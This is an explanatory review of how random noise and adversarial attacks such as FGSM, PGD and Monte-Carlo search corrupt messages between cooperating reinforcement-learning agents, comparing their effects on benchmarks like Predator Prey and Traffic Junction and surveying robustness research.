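# Noise and adversarial attacks on messages between cooperating reinforcement-learning agents

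## How cooperating agents communicate and how their messages can be corrupted

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents, such as robots in a team or cars at a junction, learn together and earn a shared reward. Each agent usually observes only part of its surroundings, so designers often let the agents send each other messages. A message may be a vector (a list of numbers), a symbol or a string of bits. The receiving agent feeds the message into its neural network along with its own observation.

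Radio noise, a broken sensor or a deliberate attacker can corrupt the messages that cooperating agents rely on. An agent that receives a corrupted message, called the victim, may act on it and reduce the team's reward. *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wittner, 2026), a review of 29 publications, lists robustness under realistic communication among the field's gaps.

### Why agents gain from messages

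In one search task, five agents look for a stationary target on a ten-by-ten grid, and each sees only its own cell and the eight around it, at most nine of the hundred cells. *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) points out that agents that exchange messages can divide the grid among themselves, and the first to reach the target can send the others its coordinates. In a version of the task that rewarded each agent separately, *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar, 2018) found that agents needed an average of about 28 steps to finish an episode (one run of the task) without messages and about 13 with them.

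The gain from communicating depends on how little each agent sees. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, observe that agents have a reason to communicate only when there are several of them and none observes the full state. Yu and colleagues accordingly tested attacks on tasks they describe as communication-critical. These tasks are a sensible place to look for damage, but the results will overstate the risk to teams that need their messages less.

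### One time step, and the model behind it

*A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication* (Cuzin-Rambaud, Matignon and Morge, 2026) describes the cycle these systems share. At each time step, every agent observes its surroundings, exchanges messages, combines what it receives with its own observation, and picks an action. The environment changes in response to all the actions together and returns a reward. During training, an algorithm also adjusts the agents' networks after they act.

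Systems differ in when agents exchange messages. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) restates an older convention in which each agent sends its message after acting, and the others receive it as an additional observation. In other systems, agents exchange one or more rounds of messages before any of them acts.

The usual formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process with communication, or Dec-POMDP-Com. "Decentralised" means that each agent chooses its own action, and "Markov" that the next state depends only on the present state and the actions taken in it. Goldman and Zilberstein presented the model in 2003. Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, write it for the study of attacks as

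$$\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{M}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{P}, R, \Upsilon, O, C, \mathcal{N}, \gamma \rangle$$

where

- $\mathcal{N} = \{1, \dots, N\}$ is the set of agents, $\mathcal{S}$ the set of states, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions and $\mathcal{M}$ the set of possible messages;
- $\mathcal{P}(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$ is the probability that state $s$ turns into $s'$ when the agents take the joint action $\mathbf{a}$, and $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ is the reward they share;
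- $\Upsilon$ is the set of observations, and $O(s, i)$ gives what agent $i$ observes in state $s$;
- $C$ is the communication protocol, which turns the outgoing messages of all agents into the incoming message $m_i^{in}$ of agent $i$;
- $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.

Each agent uses two policies to choose its actions and messages. The action policy $p_i(a_i \mid \tau_i, m_i^{in})$ gives the probability of each action, and the message policy $v_i(m_i^{out} \mid \tau_i, m_i^{in})$ gives the probability of each outgoing message. Both depend on $\tau_i$, the agent's history of observations and actions, and on $m_i^{in}$, the messages it has received. The agents are trained to maximise the expected discounted reward, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) describes the original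 model, which also included a penalty for communication. Xue and colleagues' version omits this penalty.

The transition function $\mathcal{P}$ and the reward function $R$ do not depend on the messages, so an attacker who changes a message harms the team only if the change makes some agent act differently, either immediately or at a later step.

### Kinds of message, and three designs

Designers can fix in advance what messages contain. In Food Collector, one of Yu and colleagues' tasks, an agent that comes across food meant for a teammate broadcasts the food's coordinates. In another fixed scheme, agents pass on their observations. Agents can also learn what to send, in which case nobody assigns the messages a meaning and training settles on whatever signals raise the reward. Yu and colleagues tested both fixed and learned messages because their values are distributed differently, which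 could affect both attacks and defences.

Messages can also be continuous, made of real numbers, or discrete, drawn from a finite list of symbols. With continuous messages, the training algorithm can compute a gradient, which measures how much the receiver's output would change if each number in the message changed slightly. Discrete symbols prevent that calculation. Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2022) note in *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication* that designers then use an additional reinforcement-learning algorithm to learn the message content.

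Three designs recur in the experiments:

- **CommNet**, from Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, gives each agent the average of the continuous vectors that the others send, $c_j = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{j' \neq j} h_{j'}$ for $J$ agents. Averaging dilutes a small change to one vector, but a large enough change can drag the average anywhere.
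- **TarMAC**, from Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018), in *TarMAC*, splits each continuous message into a signature and a value. The receiver computes a query vector, compares it with every signature, and gives more weight to values whose signatures match. The signature travels inside the message, so an attacker who can rewrite the message can also alter its weight.
- **RIAL**, from Foerster and colleagues, uses discrete symbols. Each agent estimates the future reward of every symbol it could send, much as it does for its actions, and usually sends the one with the highest estimate.

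An attacker can change a continuous message by any amount, while a discrete symbol seems to allow only replacement with another symbol. Some experiments, however, add continuous changes to discrete symbols. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, coded RIAL's symbols as points such as (1, 1) and (1, −1) and let the attacker add any vector of length up to 1. Those two points are 2 apart, so the attack can move a message at most halfway from one to the other, and the receiver gets a value that no teammate would send. The receiver could undo any change shorter than 1 by rounding each number to the nearest valid one.

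### The two recurring test tasks

**Predator Prey** is the search task described above, with the agents as predators. In Singh and colleagues' cooperative version, each predator loses 0.05 per step until it reaches the prey, then gains 0.05 per step for every predator there, including itself. When all five have arrived, each gains 0.25 per step.

Xue and colleagues used a different game with the same name. Three predators chase six randomly moving prey on a seven-by-seven grid, and at least two nearby predators must attempt a catch at the same time for it to succeed. A catch earns the team 10, and the penalty for a failed attempt is either 0 or 0.5, depending on the variant. Standen and colleagues also use three predators and six prey, with a reward of 10 for a catch and a penalty of 0.5 for each agent that tries and fails. These rewards mostly reflect how well the predators time a joint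 move, so they cannot be compared with rewards from the first game, which mostly reflect how soon the predators find one target.

**Traffic Junction** comes from Sukhbaatar and colleagues. Cars follow set routes through a crossing, in the standard version on a 14-by-14 grid with at most ten cars at once, and at each step a car either advances one cell or brakes. The team's reward at time $t$ is

$$r(t) = -10\,C^t - 0.01\sum_{i} \tau_i$$

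where $C^t$ is the number of collisions and $\tau_i$ the number of steps since car $i$ arrived. A car that stays on the grid for a whole 40-step episode costs about 8 in total, less than one collision. An attack that makes cars brake needlessly therefore shows up in the reward far more faintly than one that makes them crash.

An episode fails if any cars collide. With the simplest type of network, Sukhbaatar and colleagues recorded failures in 20.6% of episodes without messages and 2.2% with CommNet, and CommNet's advantage grew as they narrowed the cars' field of view. Singh and colleagues removed the cars' view of each other. On the easy map, the success rate was about 30% without messages and 93% with them.

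### What the attacker may change

*Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) considers attacks that come after training. Agents learn with clean messages in a safe setting, such as a simulator, and are then deployed where someone can alter the messages they receive. Their own observations stay accurate, which can help them defend against false messages. In an example from Yu and colleagues, an agent receives a message placing the target at (1, 1), but it has already searched that cell and found nothing, so it has reason to discount the message. A separate line of work, which includes *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), studies attacks on the observations themselves.

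An attacker may intercept messages in transit or hack the agent that sends them. Xue and colleagues assume a hijacked team member that alters its outgoing messages but otherwise behaves as before to avoid detection. Sun and colleagues also include sensor faults and communication failures in the same threat, reasoning that natural faults are no worse than deliberate attacks. That holds only if faults and attacks are subject to the same limits, since a fault that scrambles every message could well do more harm than an attacker who can alter only one.

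The attack budget limits how far a message may be changed, how many messages may be changed, and how often. The budget, the choice of receivers, and the attacker's knowledge vary widely from study to study.

| Study | Size of change | Messages changed | Who receives them | Access to the agents' networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | No limit | Fewer than half of those the victim receives | One victim | None or full |
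| Yu and colleagues | No limit | Each message with probability *p* | All receivers | None or full, depending on the attack |
| Xue and colleagues | Penalty on large changes | Those sent by one hijacked agent, or two in some tests | All receivers | None |
| Standen and colleagues | Vector length of at most 1 | A chosen number, on roughly 25%, 50% or 75% of steps | One victim at a time | Full |

Researchers usually use a limit on the size of an attacker's changes as a proxy for stealth, assuming that small changes are hard to notice. Sun and colleagues object that swapping a single word in a sentence can be a large numerical change and still look ordinary. The same limit also doesn't always allow the same amount of change. Standen and colleagues applied their limit of 1 both to RIAL's two-number messages and to shared observations, whose length depends on the task.

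The share of messages that the attacker can change matters just as much. In a team of five, each agent receives four messages, and the rule of Sun and colleagues allows the attacker to change one of them. If the attacker instead changed each message independently with a probability of one half, it would change two of the four on average, and all four in one step out of sixteen. It could then outvote a defence that follows the majority of messages, which it cannot do by changing only one.

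Standen and colleagues distinguish single-victim attacks, which alter messages that one agent receives, from broadcast attacks, which alter a message for every recipient. A broadcast attack can mislead several agents with one change, but that change has to work on agents that observe different things. An attacker with a single victim can tailor the change to that agent.

A white-box attacker knows all the inner workings of the agents' networks, a grey-box attacker knows some of them, and a black-box attacker knows none. *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (2021) notes that an attacker cannot compute gradients through the networks without their weights. A black-box attacker can still have a good deal of other information. The attacker of Xue and colleagues has no access to the networks, but it uses the hijacked agent's history and incoming messages and trains against the team's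 reward. According to *Constrained Black-Box Attacks*, earlier black-box attacks on cooperative teams, apart from noise, all assumed access to at least pairs of observations and actions.

### Changing an action and harming the team

Standen and colleagues separate attack success, meaning that the victim's action changes, from attack impact, the effect of that change on the team. Making a car brake on an empty road counts as a success but costs the team only a little time, while making it drive on at the wrong moment causes a crash. In their results for the small Traffic Junction map, with agents that shared their observations, the attack that succeeded more often had less impact. They compared two attacks that altered messages by the same method and differed only in how they chose when and whom to attack. At the highest attack rate, one changed the victim's action on every attacked step,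 but collisions stayed at 0.01 per episode, the same as with no attack. The other changed the action on only 54% of attacked steps but raised collisions to 1.48 per episode.

Some attacks improved a team's performance. In a navigation game, the team scored 1.56 without an attack and around 2 under several attacks on about a quarter of the steps. Standen and colleagues suspect that training had not brought the team to its best play.

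Studies also measure harm in different ways. Yu and colleagues report completion time, the average number of steps to finish. Because an episode stops at a fixed limit, this measure cannot distinguish a team that needed one more step from one that would never have finished. The success rate in Traffic Junction treats an episode with one collision the same as an episode with twenty, so some studies count collisions directly. Reward captures more but combines different kinds of harm. In the version of Predator Prey with diagonal moves, one attack on RIAL agents cut the reward from 35.5 to 29.7, while the number of prey caught stayed at about 4.1. According to the game's reward formula, the loss came from failed attempts at a catch, which rose from 10 to 22 per episode.

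## How each attack computes its message, and why direction matters

An attacker corrupts a message by replacing the clean vector $m$, which holds $d$ numbers, with another vector $\hat m$. Gaussian noise, random replacement, the Monte-Carlo attack, FGSM and PGD all do this without training an attacker first. They differ in how they compute $\hat m$ and in how much the attacker must know about the victim.

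Gaussian noise adds a separate random number to each number in the message:

$$\hat m = m + \sigma z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The standard deviation $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise, and about two thirds of the added numbers lie between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$. The attacker only needs access to the channel.

Random replacement discards the original message. Yu and colleagues use messages with values between −1 and 1, and draw each new value uniformly from that range, $\hat m_i \sim U(-1, 1)$. The attacker needs to know the message format but nothing about the victim.

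### Two ways to score the harm

The other three attacks search for a harmful message, so they need a score $L(\hat m)$ by which to rank candidates. One common objective is to lower the probability of the victim's best action, meaning the action it would most probably have taken on the clean message:

$$L_A(\hat m) = -\sum_i P_i(a_i^{\text{best}} \mid \hat m)$$

The sum runs over every agent that receives the message, so it has one term when there is a single victim. The agents that Standen and colleagues attack estimate a value $Q(a)$ for each action instead of a probability. The usual loss for these agents is $-\log\left(e^{\max Q} / \sum_a e^{Q(a)}\right)$, which converts the values into probabilities and grows as the top action's probability shrinks. Neither version specifies which action should replace the best one. Other losses, covered in a later section, target the worst action.

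The second objective is to maximise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the victim's action distributions before and after the attack. If $p$ is the distribution on the clean message and $\hat p$ the one on the corrupted message,

$$D_{KL}(\hat p \,\|\, p) = \sum_a \hat p(a) \log \frac{\hat p(a)}{p(a)}$$

The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. It is large when the attack gives substantial probability to an action the victim would almost never have taken. Swapping $p$ and $\hat p$ gives a different number. Yu and colleagues put the attacked distribution first, while the Maximal Action Difference attack in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) puts the clean one first.

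The two objectives can lead to different messages. Suppose a victim would choose among three actions with probabilities of 50%, 45% and 5%. One corrupted message changes these to 40%, 55% and 5%, and another changes them to 45%, 15% and 40%. The first lowers the best action's probability further and makes a different action the most probable, yet its KL divergence is only 0.02, compared with 0.62 for the second. A victim that always takes the most probable action would not change its choice in response to the second message, but one that picks at random according to the probabilities would take the third action 40% of the time instead of 5%.

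KL divergence has a theoretical justification. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (2024) builds on an earlier upper bound on how much reward a single agent can lose when its observations are attacked. The bound is proportional to the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the agent's action probabilities with and without the attack. This distance is never more than $\sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$, so a small divergence guarantees a small loss, but a large divergence need not cause a large loss because the new action may be as good as the old one.

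### Searching by sampling and by gradient

The Monte-Carlo attack generates $k$ random candidates, runs each through the victim's network, and sends the one with the highest score:

$$\hat m = \arg\max_{m^{(1)}, \dots, m^{(k)}} L(m^{(j)})$$

Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*) used an early form of this kind of search against single agents. They added several samples of bounded noise to the agent's observation, checked which action each one led to, and kept the sample whose action the agent's own value network rated lowest in the true state. Yu and colleagues instead generate ten random messages. Both kinds of search go by the same name, but searching near the clean message gives very different results from searching the whole valid range, as the example below shows.

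This attacker doesn't use gradients, but it needs the victim's other inputs at that step and a way to test messages on the victim's network or a copy of it.

FGSM comes from image recognition, where Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it. Applied to a message, it is

$$\hat m = m + \eta \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_m L(m)\big)$$

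The attacker feeds the clean message through the victim's network, computes the score, and works backwards through the network to find how the score responds to each number in the message. FGSM keeps only the signs of these responses and moves every number by the same amount $\eta$ in its harmful direction. If the limit applies to the length of the whole change, the attacker does better to keep the gradient's proportions:

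$$\hat m = m + \lambda \,\frac{\nabla_m L(m)}{\lVert \nabla_m L(m) \rVert_2}$$

PGD repeats the step and recomputes the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$m^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(m^{(t)} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla L(m^{(t)})\big)\Big)$$

where $\Pi$, the projection, moves any result that has left the permitted region back to the nearest permitted point. With a limit on each number, it simply clips the number. As Standen and colleagues explain, a one-step attack assumes that the network responds linearly, while repeated steps can correct for its curves. PGD can still stop at a message that is only the worst in its neighbourhood. To check for this, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses came out close together.

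Yu and colleagues' formula for PGD has no projection, so its five steps of 0.3 can move a number by 1.5, while their FGSM moves it by 1. PGD could therefore do more damage in that comparison simply because it makes larger changes.

The KL objective gives both gradient attacks no direction for their first step. At the clean message, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero. The Maximal Action Difference attack adds random noise to every gradient step, which moves it off the starting point. Yu and colleagues' formulas for FGSM and PGD include neither noise nor a random start, so taken literally, they would leave the message unchanged under this objective.

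Gradient attackers need the victim network's weights and current inputs. Without the weights, they can train a substitute network and compute gradients on it, hoping that a changed message that fools the substitute will also fool the victim.

### One receiver, five attacks

In a simple example, the victim reads a message of 16 numbers $m_i$ and computes a weighted sum, $s = \sum_i w_i m_i$, where each weight $w_i$ is $+\tfrac14$ or $-\tfrac14$. It advances if $s$ is at least 0 and brakes otherwise. Each number in the clean message has magnitude $\tfrac14$ and the same sign as its weight, so $s = 16 \times \tfrac14 \times \tfrac14 = 1$.

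Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ changes the score by $0.5\sum_i w_i z_i$. The variances of independent terms add, giving $16 \times \tfrac{1}{16} \times 0.25 = 0.25$, so the score's standard deviation is 0.5. The action flips only if the score falls by more than 1, or two standard deviations, which happens in 2.3% of draws. With random replacement, the new score is equally likely to be negative or positive. FGSM moves each number by 0.5 against the sign of its weight, which changes the score by $-0.5 \times 16 \times \tfrac14 = -2$, to −1, and flips the action.

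| Attack | Calculation | Chance that the action flips | Typical length of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | P(z < −2) | 2.3% | 2.0 |
| Best of ten such draws | 1 − 0.977¹⁰ | 21% | 2.1 |
| Random replacement | Symmetric around 0 | 50% | 2.5 |
| Best of ten replacements | 1 − 0.5¹⁰ | 99.9% | 2.9 |
| FGSM, η = 0.5 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 100% | 2.0 |

PGD with small steps and a total limit of 0.5 per number ends at the same message as FGSM, because the gradient of a weighted sum is the same everywhere.

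Gaussian noise and FGSM change messages by the same typical length here and differ only in direction. If the limit applied to each number rather than to the length of the whole change, the noise would have the larger budget, because 99.8% of noisy messages contain at least one number moved by more than 0.5.

Random replacement differs from the other attacks because it destroys the original information. If the clean score were 3 instead of 1, replacement would still flip the action half the time. The same Gaussian noise would flip it only about once in a billion draws, and an FGSM step of 0.5 would lower the score to 1, leaving the action unchanged. When the clean score is 1, as in the original example, FGSM turns the message into its exact negative, so the information survives with its sign reversed.

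The 50% figure also depends on the victim having no other evidence. If the victim's own observation added 1 to the score, replacement would flip the action only about 4% of the time. Experiments on tasks where agents see very little therefore tend to make replacement look strong.

### The square root of the dimension

The gap between noise and FGSM in the example follows from geometry. Let $r$ be any change of length $\rho$ to the message. A linear receiver's score changes by

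$$w \cdot r = \rho \,\lVert w \rVert \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the change and the weights. In the worst case the change points directly against the weights, $\cos\theta$ is −1, and the score falls by $\rho \lVert w \rVert$.

For a random direction, $\cos\theta$ behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of the $d$ coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages $1/d$, and the typical size of $\cos\theta$ is $1/\sqrt d$. A random change therefore typically moves the score by $\rho \lVert w \rVert / \sqrt d$, which is $\sqrt d$ times smaller than the worst case. In the example, the message has 16 numbers, so a random change typically shifts the score by 0.5, while the worst-case change shifts it by 2.

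A limit on each number leads to a similar result. If every number may move by at most $\varepsilon$, FGSM changes a linear score by $\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$, while adding $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ at random typically changes it by $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. FGSM's change is $\sqrt d$ times as large if all $d$ weights are equally large, but the two changes are the same size if the victim uses only one number in the message. FGSM's advantage therefore depends on how many numbers influence the victim, which may be far fewer than the message contains.

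Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that neural networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same effect to appear. One of their tests shows how little random noise overlaps with the harmful direction. A network for recognising handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of images altered by FGSM. Training on images with a random $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ added to each pixel lowered that error rate only to 86.2%, while training on FGSM images lowered it to 17.9%.

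Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proved the square-root result for linear classifiers in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*. They compared the smallest change that flips a decision with the largest random change that flips it no more than a chosen fraction of the time. When that fraction is 1% and the input has $d$ numbers, the random change is between about $0.31\sqrt d$ and $1.07\sqrt d$ times as long as the smallest change. With 2,500 numbers, it is at least 15 times as long. With 16 numbers, a tighter version of their upper limit puts the ratio between 1.2 and 2.8.

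The extension to curved decision boundaries followed a year later, from Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*. A decision boundary is the surface in input space where the network's choice changes. To measure its curvature, they fit the largest possible ball against each point of the boundary, on either side, and take the inverse of the smallest radius they find. They also consider an attacker who can search for the worst change within $m$ randomly chosen directions out of $d$. If the curvature is small enough compared with the distance to the boundary, then with high probability

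$$0.875\sqrt{\zeta_1}\,\sqrt{\frac dm} \;\le\; \frac{\text{smallest flipping change within the } m \text{ directions}}{\text{smallest flipping change overall}} \;\le\; 1.45\sqrt{\zeta_2}\,\sqrt{\frac dm}$$

The factors $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ are close to 1 when $m$ is large, but far apart when $m$ is 1, the case of purely random noise. An attacker who can search 1% of the directions needs a change only about ten times as long as the best one. In tests on image networks, with $m$ between $d$ and $d/100$, the measured ratio was on average within 10% of $\sqrt{d/m}$. The boundaries of those networks must therefore be fairly flat near ordinary images.

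Later work asked how often random sampling would find a harmful direction at all. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, consider an input at distance $\epsilon$ from a flat boundary and draw random changes from a ball of radius $\delta$ around it. The probability that a draw crosses the boundary is at most

$$\frac12\left(1 - \frac{\epsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{d/2}$$

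and so shrinks exponentially as $d$ grows. With $\delta$ twice as large as $\epsilon$, the limit is 5% for 16 numbers and 0.005% for 64.

Their experiments showed the same pattern. When a network sorted small colour photographs into one of two classes, a gradient attack could fool it on about 90% of test images. They tried 2,000 random changes on each of these images, up to five times as long as the successful attack, and only 2.6% of the images were misclassified even once. At up to ten times the length, the figure was 41%. On much larger photographs, with 150,528 numbers each, 2,000 random changes at up to ten times the length fooled one network at least once on only 2.5% of images, and another on 1.4%. A system can therefore pass a long test with random noise and still be easy to attack.

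The most recent work, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026), complicates the link with dimension. The researchers trained networks on the same images at four resolutions and found that attacks needed smaller changes per pixel as resolution rose. For one network, the mean squared change needed for a 90% success rate fell from $2.9 \times 10^{-5}$ at 64 × 64 pixels to $6.6 \times 10^{-6}$ at 400 × 400. But the larger images contain 39 times as many numbers, so the total length of the change roughly tripled. Higher resolution therefore made attacks easier only if the attacker has to limit the change per pixel rather than its total length. The researchers also found that real images violate the assumptions behind several arguments that such attacks are inevitable, and left open whether geometry or network design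 is the main cause.

### Short messages, discrete symbols and large changes

These results come from images with hundreds or thousands of numbers, but messages between agents can be far shorter. The table below gives exact figures for a linear receiver whose weights all have the same magnitude, when the attacker's changes are twice as long as the shortest change that flips the action.

| Numbers in the message | Random directions that flip the action | Best of ten random directions |
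|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 98% |
| 4 | 20% | 89% |
| 16 | 2% | 19% |
| 64 | 0.001% | 0.01% |

A gradient has little advantage over ten random tries when a message consists of two numbers, as in the coded RIAL symbols that Standen and colleagues attacked, but it is necessary when a message has 64.

An attacker who must send a valid discrete symbol has no direction to follow, but can try every symbol. Even ten random picks from a vocabulary of four will include the most harmful symbol 94% of the time, so the Monte-Carlo attack comes close to the best possible attack.

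Large budgets also narrow the gap between random and gradient-based attacks. A gradient describes how the network responds near the clean message and may be misleading farther away. Mądry and colleagues observed that harmful changes lined up less well with the gradient as the permitted size grew. If the attacker may send any value in the valid range, even random messages can be very harmful, as the replacements in the example were.

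The effect of random noise also depends on the victim's confidence. Sutton and colleagues constructed a case in which typical inputs get closer to the boundary as the dimension grows, and random noise does not become harmless. Noise can similarly affect an agent that is nearly indifferent between two actions. If the clean score in the example were 0.1, Gaussian noise would flip the action 42% of the time. But these flips may do the team little harm if the victim is nearly indifferent because both actions are about equally good.

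### From one step to a whole episode

The calculations so far concern a single decision, but an episode contains many. At 2.3% per step, the noise in the example would flip at least one action in about 60% of 40-step episodes. Where one wrong move causes a collision, noise that rarely changes the action at any one step can still do serious damage.

A victim with memory may resist noise better. If it averages four successive messages with the same content, independent noise partly cancels, and the chance of a flip drops from 2.3% to about 0.003%. Averaging does not weaken a gradient attack that pushes in the same direction every time.

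Both gradient-attack objectives score only the victim's next action, so they can miss a message that barely changes that action but leaves false information in the victim's memory and causes harm ten steps later. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore calls gradient attacks "greedy" and separates them from learned attacks, which aim at long-term harm. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) compared random noise, the Maximal Action Difference attack and a learned attacker by total reward per episode. The direction that most harms the next action need not be the one that reduces that reward the most.

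## What random noise does without any attacker

Random noise can corrupt every message at once and last for the whole episode. Its size has no limit, whereas an attacker usually keeps its changes small to avoid detection.

Random noise affects every message, which partly makes up for its lack of direction. With the receiver in the earlier example, Gaussian noise flipped 2.3% of decisions. If ten cars faced that risk at each of 40 steps, noise would flip about nine decisions per episode. An attacker that could reach only one car, on a quarter of the steps, would flip ten if it never failed. The attacker would still have the advantage of being able to wait for the moments when a wrong move causes a collision.

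### Noisy, lost and cut messages

Heat in electronic components, inaccurate sensors and radio interference add small errors to the numbers in a message. Other faults remove numbers altogether. Zhang, Lin and Zhang (2020), in *Succinct and Robust Multi-Agent Communication With Temporal Message Control*, name fading signals and congested routers as two major causes of lost messages on wireless links. A network can resend a lost message, but this can take up to several seconds, too long for a car that must act immediately.

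A message can also arrive in part. Vindbjerg, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-based Hierarchical Variational Information Bottleneck for Robust Multi-Agent Communication under Variable Bandwidth*, study robots whose bandwidth changes with distance, interference and obstacles, so that only the first $k$ numbers get through:

$$\hat m_i = \begin{cases} m_i & \text{if } i \le k \\ 0 & \text{if } i > k \end{cases}$$

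Losing the whole message corresponds to $k = 0$. In the earlier example, where the clean message gave a score of 1, a lost message gives 0 and the victim must rely on its own observation. Half the message gives 0.5, which leaves the action unchanged. Cutting the message can't make the score negative here, because every number in it supports the same action. If the second half of a message corrected the first, losing the second half could reverse the decision.

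A receiver can often tell that a message is missing or short, and can fall back on older information, but a slightly wrong number is harder to detect.

### Gaussian noise and attacks across 18 tasks

*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, from October 2025, tested noise and attacks on the same teams in 82,620 experiments, using about 230,000 GPU hours. These combined 18 tasks, 34 models trained with different settings, 27 test conditions and 5 random seeds. The tasks cover four environments: robotic hands that handle objects together, swarms of quadrotor drones, traffic networks, and power grids in which solar inverters regulate the voltage. The 27 conditions are one undisturbed test and 13 disturbances, each tested both while it lasted and after it ended.

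Six of the disturbances alter what agents observe. They are Gaussian noise, the Maximal Action Difference attack and a learned attack, each in two versions. One version disturbs every agent with a budget of $\epsilon = 0.1$, and the other disturbs a single agent with $\epsilon = 0.2$.

Noise and attacks therefore have the same nominal budget, but the study does not specify whether $\epsilon$ is the standard deviation of the noise or a cap on it. If it is the standard deviation, noise changes about a third of the numbers by more than $\epsilon$. If it is a cap, noise changes most of the numbers by less than an attack that shifts every number by the full $\epsilon$.

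The two versions also differ in the amount of noise. If every number moves by about $\epsilon$, the length of the total change grows with the square root of the number of agents, and the two versions have equal lengths only for a team of four. In the largest power grid, which has 38 agents, noise on all of them is about three times as long as noise on one. With two drones, noise on both is shorter than noise on one.

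The study shows the damage from each disturbance only in plots, so its text gives no ratio between the harm from noise and from attacks. It uses Gaussian noise as a baseline and describes it as "simple and relatively easy to mitigate". This description fits the finding that random directions are mostly harmless, but it is a general judgement rather than a measurement.

The models that cooperated best in normal conditions also tended to do best under mild disturbances, but this link weakened steadily as the disturbances grew. The researchers therefore recommend ordinary training for better cooperation against small disturbances, and dedicated defences against large ones.

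They also found that changing the training settings raised performance under disturbance by 35% on average. That figure averages over all kinds of disturbance, and they chose the best settings for each task using the same measures they reported, so a team facing a new kind of noise may gain less.

One drone task shows why persistent disturbance matters. Under small changes chosen by the gradient attack, two drones flew close to their goals but kept drifting away. When the drones restarted from the disturbed positions with clean observations, both reached their goals. Persistent Gaussian noise could also spoil fine control this way, though probably less, since its errors partly cancel over time.

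### When noisy observations stand in for noisy messages

The 2025 experiments add noise to observations, not to messages, even for the traffic agents, which use messages from their neighbours. The results apply to messages most directly when agents send each other their raw observations, because the receiving network then gets the same kind of numbers on the same scale.

When agents share observations, sensor noise is likely to do more harm than noise of the same size on the radio link. A faulty sensor corrupts the readings used by its owner and by every agent that receives them. Noise on the link leaves the owner's copy intact, and the receiver can still check the message against its own clean observations.

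Learned messages can have a different scale, and the receiver may combine them in a way that reduces noise. In a team of five using CommNet, each agent averages the four messages it receives, so if their noise is independent, the average has half as much noise as one message. Averaging does not reduce an error that a burst of interference adds equally to all four.

### Teaching agents to tolerate noise

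Researchers began adding noise to messages during training about a decade ago. In 2016, Foerster and colleagues did so in a design called Differentiable Inter-Agent Learning (DIAL). Its agents exchange continuous values during training and bits afterwards:

$$\hat m = \begin{cases} \text{logistic}(m + \sigma z) & \text{in training} \\ 1 \text{ if } m > 0, \text{ otherwise } 0 & \text{after training} \end{cases}$$

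The logistic function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With $\sigma = 2$, the setting Foerster and colleagues used in most of their experiments, noise flips the sign of a value of 1 in 31% of cases, but of a value of 6 in only 0.1%. Agents can therefore communicate more reliably by sending values far from zero. In a puzzle where prisoners communicate through a light switch, the values stayed near the middle without noise and split into two separate groups with it. Foerster and colleagues wanted messages that would survive rounding to bits, and the channel had no noise after training.

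Later work added noise to the channel itself. *Learning-Based Physical Layer Communications for Multi-agent Collaboration* (2018) flipped bits at random and compared learned messages with a conventional error-correcting code. The code worked well when 5% of bits flipped. At 20%, errors accumulated in the agents' observations and the code's performance fell as training went on, while the learned messages continued to work well. *Effective Communications* (2021) illustrates one weakness of codes designed separately from the task. In its example, a scout follows a teammate's instructions to reach a treasure. After a transmission error, the scout decodes a move very different from the best one and needs an extra step.

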